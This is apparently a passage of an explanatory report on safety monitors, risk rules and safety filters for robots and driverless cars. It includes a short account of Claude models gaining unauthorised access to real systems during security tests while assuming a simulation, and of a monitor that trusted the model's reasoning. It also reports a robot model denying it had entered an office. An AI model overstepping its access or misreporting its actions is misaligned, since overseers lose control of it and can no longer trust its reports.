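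Combining frames helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose the system looks at groups of five frames and raises an alarm only when at least four pass the threshold, and that 1 group in 10,000 is unfamiliar throughout. The probability of a false alarm in a normal group would be

$$5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx0.00003$$

The detector would also catch nearly 98% of the unfamiliar groups, and about three alarms in four would be real.

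But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so their errors are not independent. If the reflection in a puddle sets off the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next four. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, so that 0.5% of normal groups of five frames set off the detector in every frame. There would then be about 50 false alarms for each correct one. Combining frames also cannot reveal an object that the detector misses in every frame. Collecting five frames at ten a second takes half a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres.

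### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different things

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise many alarms when nothing was about to go wrong. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. On average, changing the pole's mass did little harm, while stronger gravity and some pole lengths did more.

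Hodge and colleagues describe a common kind of change in which this can happen, called covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answers do not. An example is when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but a good model may still recognise them.

Familiar situations can also be dangerous. A car that follows another too closely on a road it has driven many times is in danger, even though its camera images are ordinary. A road sign that the model failed to learn, despite having enough pictures of it, could also look familiar to a detector based on the training data.

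Lin and colleagues therefore predict violations of a safety rule directly. Their rule is that a car must stay more than a distance $c$ from every obstacle, and the monitor computes how much room it will have to spare:

$$\rho=\min_{t'}\min_i\, d(s_{t'},o_i)-c$$

Here $d(s_{t'},o_i)$ is the distance between the car at a future time $t'$ and obstacle $i$, so a negative $\rho$ means the car breaks the rule.

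1. A learned model predicts the car's next five positions from its last five.
2. The monitor calculates $\rho$ for the predicted path.
3. It compares $\rho$ with a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts this margin as outcomes arrive.
4. It raises an alarm if $\rho$ is smaller than the margin.

For example, if the limit is 0.3 metres and the predicted path comes within 0.5 metres of a wall, $\rho$ is 0.2 metres. The path obeys the rule, but the alarm would still go off with a margin of 0.25 metres.

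Large margins cause false alarms, so the researchers also train additional prediction models on cases where predictions were badly wrong. The monitor then uses whichever model best fits the current movements.

Both experiments used simulated racing cars steered by neural networks. In one, a car drove around a square corridor 1.5 metres wide, guided by 21 lidar beams, while the researchers removed some beams or added noise. In the other, they trained a car on a two-lane track with one other vehicle, then tested it with up to five. The table gives results for the most severe version of each change, for which the longest possible warning was five time steps.

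| Change | Violations caught, prediction alone | Violations caught, full monitor | Alarms that were real, prediction alone | Alarms that were real, full monitor | Average warning, full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% | 4.75 steps |
| Strong lidar noise | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% | 4.89 steps |
| Up to five other vehicles | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% | 4.93 steps |

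The full monitor catches nearly all violations but raises more false alarms. The safety margin alone caught 96–97% of violations with noise or extra vehicles, but only 56% with missing beams, where the additional training accounts for the rest of the improvement. That training requires data from the changed conditions, so it cannot help the first time a car encounters them.

The monitor's mathematical guarantee applies only to averages over long periods. With the settings used, the margin is guaranteed to be large enough in at least a fraction $0.9 - 21/T$ of $T$ time steps, on average. The corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps, and for 200 steps the guaranteed fraction is about 79%. On roads where violations are rarer than in the simulations, a smaller share of alarms would be real, for the same reason as in the example with 10,000 frames.

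A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has error-free data on the car's state, the map and the obstacles. They do this to separate monitoring from perception, but perception is often what fails. A monitor that relied on the paths that Uber's software predicted in Tempe would not have forecast a collision until shortly before the impact.

Out-of-distribution detection can help with this problem. Hodge and colleagues include it in the case for a system's safety because safety claims hold only within the operational design domain, so the system must recognise when it has left that domain. They also use the term to cover detecting unsafe outputs, such as dangerous plans. Out-of-distribution detection and rule-based monitoring therefore conflict less than the criticism by Lin and colleagues suggests. A detector can give a reason to doubt the perception system's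 output, while a rule-based monitor assumes that output is correct and estimates whether an accident is close.

### Failures of robots and software agents

The difference between unfamiliar and unsafe is especially important for robots run by general-purpose models, because their makers want them to do tasks they have not been trained on. According to *SAFE*, vision-language-action models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. An alarm for every new task would make such a robot useless for new tasks, but without any alarm, about half of its attempts at them would fail without warning.

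The best detector in *SAFE* is the small network in the last row of the earlier table. It takes less than a millisecond to estimate from the robot model's features whether an attempt is failing. In one simulated example, a robot missed an object with its gripper but carried on as if it were holding it, and the detector raised an alarm. *SAFE* also tested the detector on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. On tasks left out of its training, it again separated successes from failures better than the other methods. *SAFE* used conformal prediction to set the detector's threshold and limit false alarms during successful attempts, but did so on familiar tasks, so the limit may not hold on new ones.

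Collecting failed attempts takes time and can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two scores that need no examples of failure. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's features from those in its training data. The other compares successive plans. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. If the plans repeatedly differ where they overlap, something is probably wrong.

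A single change of plan is often harmless, so the researchers smooth the disagreement score over time. Each smoothed score is one tenth the new value plus nine tenths the previous smoothed score, so a sudden, lasting disagreement takes seven planning steps to reach half its full effect. The feature distance needs no smoothing and often gives an earlier warning.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the combination on six real tasks with two robot models, making about 80 attempts per task and model. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the failures. The combination scored from 0.86 to 1.00 for one model and from 0.63 to 0.96 for the other. Combining the scores does not always help. When the second model handled blocks, plan disagreement alone scored 0.95, feature distance 0.73 and the combination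 0.81, presumably because either score can set off the combined alarm, so false alarms from both are included. The method added only 1–2% to the models' response time.

It can miss failures in which the features look normal and the plans agree, such as when a robot stops confidently halfway through or ignores its instructions. The paper warns that robots working near people cannot rely on it alone for safety. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), addresses this gap by using a vision-language model to answer questions about the robot's progress from video. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is meant to warn earlier. It predicts how a proposed movement would change the situation and estimates the risk of failure before the robot moves.

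General-purpose language models can now control robots, but they still fail often. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes across ten tasks, and the next best in 43. In all the navigation episodes that didn't involve moving a package, every model steered the robot to its goal, but together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

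A moderately good failure detector looks better on a robot that fails often than on a reliable one. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful episodes. If the robot fails in 39 of every 100 episodes, 72% of the alarms will be real. If the robot improves until it fails in only 1 of every 100, just 4% will be real. Developers therefore need to test a detector again as the robot improves.

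Asking a model whether something has gone wrong is not a reliable way to find out. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered questions about a scenario in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Another denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

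Language models that carry out tasks on computers can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real external systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from the most serious incident, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as real. Anthropic's new live monitors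 reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which examined the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's argument that the surroundings were simulated. A monitor is therefore safer if it can check the surroundings without relying on the model's account of them.

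## Choosing a cautious action

A warning or a low confidence score prevents an accident only if the machine then acts differently. Almost every action, including stopping, carries some risk, so designers need a rule for choosing between actions when the outcome is uncertain.

### Four rules for weighing harm

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. It can keep its speed and brake if someone steps out, keep its speed and swerve into the other lane, slow down early, or stop and wait. The table gives invented harm scores for these options. Delay counts as a small harm, and the score for stopping also includes the risk of a collision from behind.

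| Action | Nobody steps out (90%) | Someone does, other lane empty (8%) | Someone does, other lane occupied (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, brake if needed | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Keep speed, swerve if needed | 0 | 2 | 150 |
| Slow down early | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Stop and wait | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Four common rules each lead to a different action.

| Action | Expected harm | Probability of harm above 20 | Average harm in the worst 10% of cases | Greatest harm |
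|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, brake if needed | 2.5 | 10% | 25 | 25 |
| Keep speed, swerve if needed | 3.2 | 2% | 31.6 | 150 |
| Slow down early | 3.5 | 0% | 8.4 | 18 |
| Stop and wait | 12 | 0% | 12 | 12 |

To minimize expected harm, the car weights the harm of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the lowest total, which here is to keep its speed and rely on its brakes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. The choice also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of someone stepping out were above about 15% instead of 10%, and the other lane were occupied just as often, slowing down early would have the lowest expected harm.

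A chance constraint limits how often the harm $Z$ may exceed some level $c$:

$$P(Z>c)\le\delta$$

The planner then optimises something else, such as travel time, among the remaining actions. With $c=20$ and $\delta=5\%$, the constraint rules out braking late, and swerving is the quickest action left. The choice would be the same even if the head-on crash were a thousand times worse, because the constraint limits only how often harm exceeds 20. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where some bad outcomes are much worse than others.

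Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Here $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$, the value at risk, is the lowest level that $Z$ exceeds with a probability of at most $u$. For slowing down early, the worst 10% of cases consist of the 8% with a harm of 6 and the 2% with a harm of 18, so the average is (0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × 18) / 0.10 = 8.4. This is the lowest average in the table, so the car slows down. CVaR also gives some protection against a wrong model. With $\alpha=10\%$, it equals the highest possible expected harm if each outcome's true probability can be up to ten times the estimate. But the choice of $\alpha$ is a matter of judgement, and with $\alpha=1\%$ the car would stop and wait.

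To be safe against every case in a stated set, the car chooses the action whose greatest harm across those cases is lowest, which here is stopping. The rule is useless unless the set is limited, since a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage", as Majumdar and Pavone put it. The choice then depends on which cases the designers include. If they forgot that the other lane might be occupied, the greatest harm from swerving would appear to be 2, and the car would swerve, which can end in a head-on crash.

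Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. Expected harm, CVaR and greatest harm meet all six. Adding the variance to the average, which is popular in robotics, fails a very basic one, because it can rate one plan as safer than another that never does more harm. In their example, a plan with equally likely harms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75, while one with harms of 2, 2, 3 and 4 gets a safer score of 3.44.

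### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies a stated set of cases to driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for the car never to cause an accident. They don't try to prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

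For a car following another, the worst case in the set is that the lead car brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$ until it stops. Meanwhile the car behind accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\text{own}}$. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right]_+$$

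where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response takes 0.5 seconds, and the acceleration during it is 3 m/s². With own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
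| No acceleration during the response | 35 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Lead braking of 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Lead braking of 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 68 m |

The assumption about the car's own brakes matters most here. If rain halved the braking of both cars, the gap would have to be 76 metres, so a car that did not detect the wet road could be 33 metres too close.

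Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the one in front, provided that the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the lengthwise rules with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But no proof can show that 8 m/s² is the right braking limit to assume for the car ahead. A very high limit would cover more cases but require gaps too large for traffic to flow normally, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

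The RSS formula has no term for errors in the measured gap or speeds, which its inventors handle separately. The formula for industrial robots that share a workspace with people does include measurement error. ISO's technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) defines the protective separation distance as

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far a person can walk towards the robot while it reacts and stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while reacting, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. $C$ allows for an arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ is the possible error in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ is the possible error in the robot's.

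For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.4 seconds. If $C$ is 0.2 metres, $Z_d$ is 0.1 metres and $Z_r$ is 0.02 metres, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 1.42 metres. If a worse camera raised $Z_d$ to 0.4 metres, the robot would have to stop whenever someone came within 1.72 metres. A factory with poor sensing therefore loses floor space or production, which gives it a reason to buy a better sensor.

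### Speed near hidden areas

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle just beyond its view only if it can stop within the distance it can see, $D$. It travels $v\rho$ before the brakes act and $v^2/2b$ while braking at a constant rate $b$. Setting the sum equal to $D$ and solving for the speed gives

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{b^2\rho^2+2bD}-b\rho$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car that can see 30 metres ahead can travel at up to 13.6 m/s (30 mph). If it can see only 10 metres, the limit is 7.2 m/s (16 mph). For a pedestrian behind a parked van, $D$ is the distance to the place where the pedestrian might step out. This distance shrinks as the car gets closer.

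Slowing down early also gives a smoother ride than reacting at the last moment. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, where its view shrank from 50 to 15 metres. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so by the formula above it needed to slow to about 11 m/s. They compared three planners, with and without a stationary vehicle beyond the crest.

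A car whose planner considered only visible objects kept its speed and could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, prevented the crash. But the filter braked hard even when the road was clear, and the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The researchers' own planner slowed down in advance and never needed the filter. It looks for the path that would be best if nobody appears, but accepts a path only if the car could still brake safely for anything that might be hidden.

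The simulation had a single lane and assumed perfect detection of everything in view, so it shows the benefit of planning ahead but not how safe a real car would be. Nyberg and colleagues list three real collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which cars run by the driverless-taxi company Waymo hit a car hidden by a bus, a cyclist hidden by a truck, and a turning vehicle hidden by an SUV. Keeping to the speed limit doesn't always prevent such collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes simulated collisions with vehicles that had been hidden from view, in which the Waymo car had the right of way and was within the limit.

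A car can also move sideways to see more, though this often helps less. If someone stands half a metre beyond the front of a parked van and half a metre in from its side, then by similar triangles a roof sensor two metres out from the van's side can first detect them from two metres short of the van's front. Moving the sensor half a metre further out adds only half a metre of warning, although it also leaves more room to pass. According to *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), expert drivers near hidden areas usually change their speed rather than their path.

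RSS also has a rule about hidden areas, but it lets a car ignore "unreasonable" situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child suddenly jumping into the road from behind a parked car. A car could therefore follow RSS and still be going too fast to stop for that child.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 that morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She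 had minor injuries.

The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. About 40 feet earlier, it had left a zone with a 15 mph limit.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated with a model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

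Five days later, the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that a careful driver would have responded to these signs before the girl was visible, and that Waymo's comparison tests only what happens after the girl became visible.

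Waymo's published method supports him on this. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. That is a demanding standard for reactions, since every real driver sometimes looks away. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's mistake. But the tests cover only responses to conflicts that others start, so they don't show whether the car should have approached more slowly.

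Waymo's figures give a rough estimate of how much speed mattered. At a constant braking rate, a car's braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car that braked from the same point at the same rate, but from 15 mph, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, whatever that rate was. This holds for speeds up to about 16 mph. The margin is thin given that the reported speeds are approximate, but the slower car would also have arrived a little later, when the girl was further across.

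The same method can estimate how much the car's quick reaction helped. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 93 units, so Waymo's model human driver must have started braking later than the car. If both braked at 8 m/s², the delay was about a quarter of a second. If the car took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to respond, the model driver would have had to approach at about 13 mph to stop in time. The car's faster reaction was therefore equivalent to approaching about 3 mph slower. Waymo is right that this made the collision less severe, but a human driver who had slowed to 13 mph because of the children would have avoided it.

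Slowing down early doesn't require an unusually cautious decision rule. In the parked van example, it has the lowest expected harm once the chance of someone stepping out exceeds about 15%. The scene outside the school gave good reasons to estimate a higher chance, but Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether the car took them into account.

In Waymo's favour, the car was travelling 8 mph below the speed limit, and a human driving at the limit would have hit the girl much harder. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), wants Waymo to release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. In the same article, Koopman says that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

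In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference driver that can also represent a person who anticipates danger and avoids a conflict altogether. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Such a model could address Koopman's objection if Waymo started the comparison before the car turned onto 24th Street and let the model set its own speed.

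### The costs of excess caution

A planner that guards against everything may find no acceptable action and freeze. For example, a car could hardly move in traffic if it had to stay out of every one of the earlier prediction circles, which have a radius of 24 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a driver who changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed at all. In dense traffic, that driver would wait indefinitely and block the lane.

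Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power outage, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers and still delay an ambulance, and a planner that counts only the car's own collisions leaves out that harm.

Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Rear-end collisions made up most of the Uber test fleet's crashes and incidents before Tempe, but by themselves they are weak evidence of excess caution. In May 2024, for example, a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway, and Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. To show that caution caused a rear-end collision, investigators would need to know whether the car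 in front braked without good reason.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests measure this drawback only partly. The collision count excludes impacts solely to the rear of the car. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* argues that this exclusion doesn't affect the comparison with the human model, and the separate injury measure includes those impacts. However, the tests don't estimate the risk that an evasive manoeuvre will lead to a crash with a vehicle that wasn't involved in the original conflict.

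Slowing down early, and only where there is a reason to, has much smaller drawbacks. Driving 200 metres past a school at 13 mph instead of 17 adds about 8 seconds to a trip, and drivers behind have time to adjust if the car slows early. Driving at 13 mph everywhere would lengthen a 10-kilometre trip from 15 minutes at 25 mph to 29 minutes. Worries about blocked traffic are therefore a poor argument against slowing down beside a line of cars dropping off children, though they are a good argument against a low speed limit for driverless cars on every street.

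## Safety filters and backup controllers

Even a cautious planner can issue a dangerous command if its software has a fault or its perception is wrong. Engineers therefore often add a separate component that can override the planner. This may be a backup controller, which takes over completely, or a safety filter, which changes a command only when it could lead to harm. In Tempe, Volvo's factory braking system could have overridden the planner if Uber had not switched it off.

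### The Simplex architecture

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no current method can prove that a network as large as those in driverless cars always behaves safely. A simple braking controller is much easier to check. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in his 2001 article *Using simplicity to control complexity*, makes use of this difference. A capable controller that nobody has fully checked normally runs the machine, and a switch hands control to a simple backup that engineers have checked when the machine gets close to danger.

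The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, would avoid every failure and reach a condition it can maintain, such as standing still. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 m/s, its backup brakes at 2 m/s², and a monitor checks the state ten times a second. The robot needs 1 metre to stop. But if the capable controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check, the robot will travel 0.21 metres, reach 2.2 m/s and then need another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the wall is less than 1.42 metres away, because waiting until 1 metre is left would often be too late.

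The safety argument depends on the backup, the monitor and the switch. It requires no assumptions about the capable controller, which could be a neural network or a person.

### Backups in aircraft

Aircraft engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to limit the behaviour of aircraft functions that are too complex to check fully by the usual methods.

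The most convincing evidence that a backup can prevent accidents comes from the F-16 fighter jet, where the unchecked controller is the pilot. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. On its web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, but its figure is consistent with the count in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) of eight pilots and seven aircraft saved by 2019. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable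 aircraft into the ground. The number of saves cannot confirm this estimate, because it leaves out any crashes that still happened.

Nuisance warnings were the main limitation of earlier systems, and pilots quickly learned to ignore them (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998, *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*). Auto GCAS limits unnecessary activations by acting very late and then manoeuvring hard. It takes control only once it is too late for a pilot to react (Aviation Today, 2018), so an alert pilot would normally have acted already.

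Pulling up hard allows the system to start the manoeuvre late. At a constant 200 m/s, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive loses about 130 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, but about 510 metres in a 2 g pull-up. A gentler system would have to intervene much higher and would often interrupt ordinary low flying.

Developers tested the automatic ground collision avoidance system both for failures to prevent collisions and for unnecessary activations. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. The last flight crossed the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check whether low flying would trigger the system, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of jet, according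 to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

### Control barrier functions

Taking over completely makes sense for a rare emergency, but it would be disruptive for a robot that works close to obstacles all day. A filter based on a control barrier function makes smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. They then require that each command $u$ satisfy

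$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a gain that engineers choose. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one. The filter outputs the command closest to the proposed command $u_{\text{des}}$ that meets this condition:

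$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

Suppose a robot is 12 metres from an obstacle and must stay at least 2 metres away. Then $h$ is 12 − 2 = 10 metres, and it falls at the robot's approach speed $v$. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the condition is $v\le0.5\times10$, so the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s. The filter leaves a planned speed of 3 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 7 m/s to 5 m/s. At 4 metres from the obstacle, $h$ is 2 metres and the limit is 1 m/s.

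Engineers can also allow for known errors. If the robot can move up to 0.5 m/s faster than commanded, the command must stay at least 0.5 m/s below the limit, so the highest safe command at 12 metres is 4.5 m/s.

This calculation assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the limit falls. At 5 m/s, that requires braking at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 m/s². A robot that could brake at only 1 m/s² would need 12.5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle, even though 5 m/s satisfied the condition at the start. Engineers therefore have to choose an $h$ that accounts for the limits of the brakes or motors, which is difficult for complicated machines.

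Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state. They take $h$ to be the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including a check that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad\lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

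If $\beta$ were 0.01 per metre, the backup would supply 0.7% of the command with 500 metres of margin left, 37% with 100 metres, and all of it with none. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden takeover.

Singletary and colleagues tested a safety filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with pilots deliberately trying to break the limits. The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both boundaries. They report success in all 14 tests.

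In the test of a 4 g limit, however, the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The guarantee was based on a simplified model of the aircraft, in which this overshoot could not happen. The excess was harmless here, but it shows that a guarantee proved for a model doesn't hold exactly for the real machine. Engineers would need to set the limit slightly below the load they want to avoid.

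### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A hand-designed backup may be far from the best escape available. A filter built around it will then intervene in states that a better manoeuvre could have saved. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates the best escape from every state. Let $\ell(x)$ be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let $f(x,u)$ be the next state after command $u$. The safety value $V$ satisfies

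$$V(x)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

$V(x)$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it chooses the best commands from now on. A car that is 5 metres from a wall but needs 8 metres to stop has a positive current margin $\ell$ but a negative $V$, because it can no longer avoid the wall. The calculation starts with each state's margin as its value, then repeatedly updates that value from those of the states reachable next, until the values stop changing. The result shows when a filter must act and which command it should use.

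The standard method stores $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million values. The aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used has eight variables, so it would need $10^{16}$ values, or 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Their model of a small drone has 13 variables and would need $10^{26}$ values.

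### Filters learned from camera images

A robot arm's camera image contains thousands of numbers, and a failure such as a spill is hard to define with a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses both problems with a world model, a network that compresses images into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. A classifier trained on labelled examples identifies the codes that represent failures. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, then approximates $V$ and a backup policy entirely inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to practise near real accidents.

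This gives up an important advantage of Simplex, where engineers have checked the backup. Here, the safety value and the backup both come from learned predictions, which can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a dangerous area. When the world model predicted a path into that area, the car suddenly jumped to a safe place in the predicted images. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive on.

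Their solution is to treat unfamiliar transitions as failures.

1. They train several networks to predict the next code from the current code and action.
2. They measure how much the networks disagree, separating disagreement from the chance variation that each network expects.
3. They use conformal prediction on held-out runs to set a threshold for the disagreement.
4. They count every transition above the threshold as a failure, then recompute the safety value and backup policy so that the robot avoids both known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

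In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With its threshold raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of unsafe states.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
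|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
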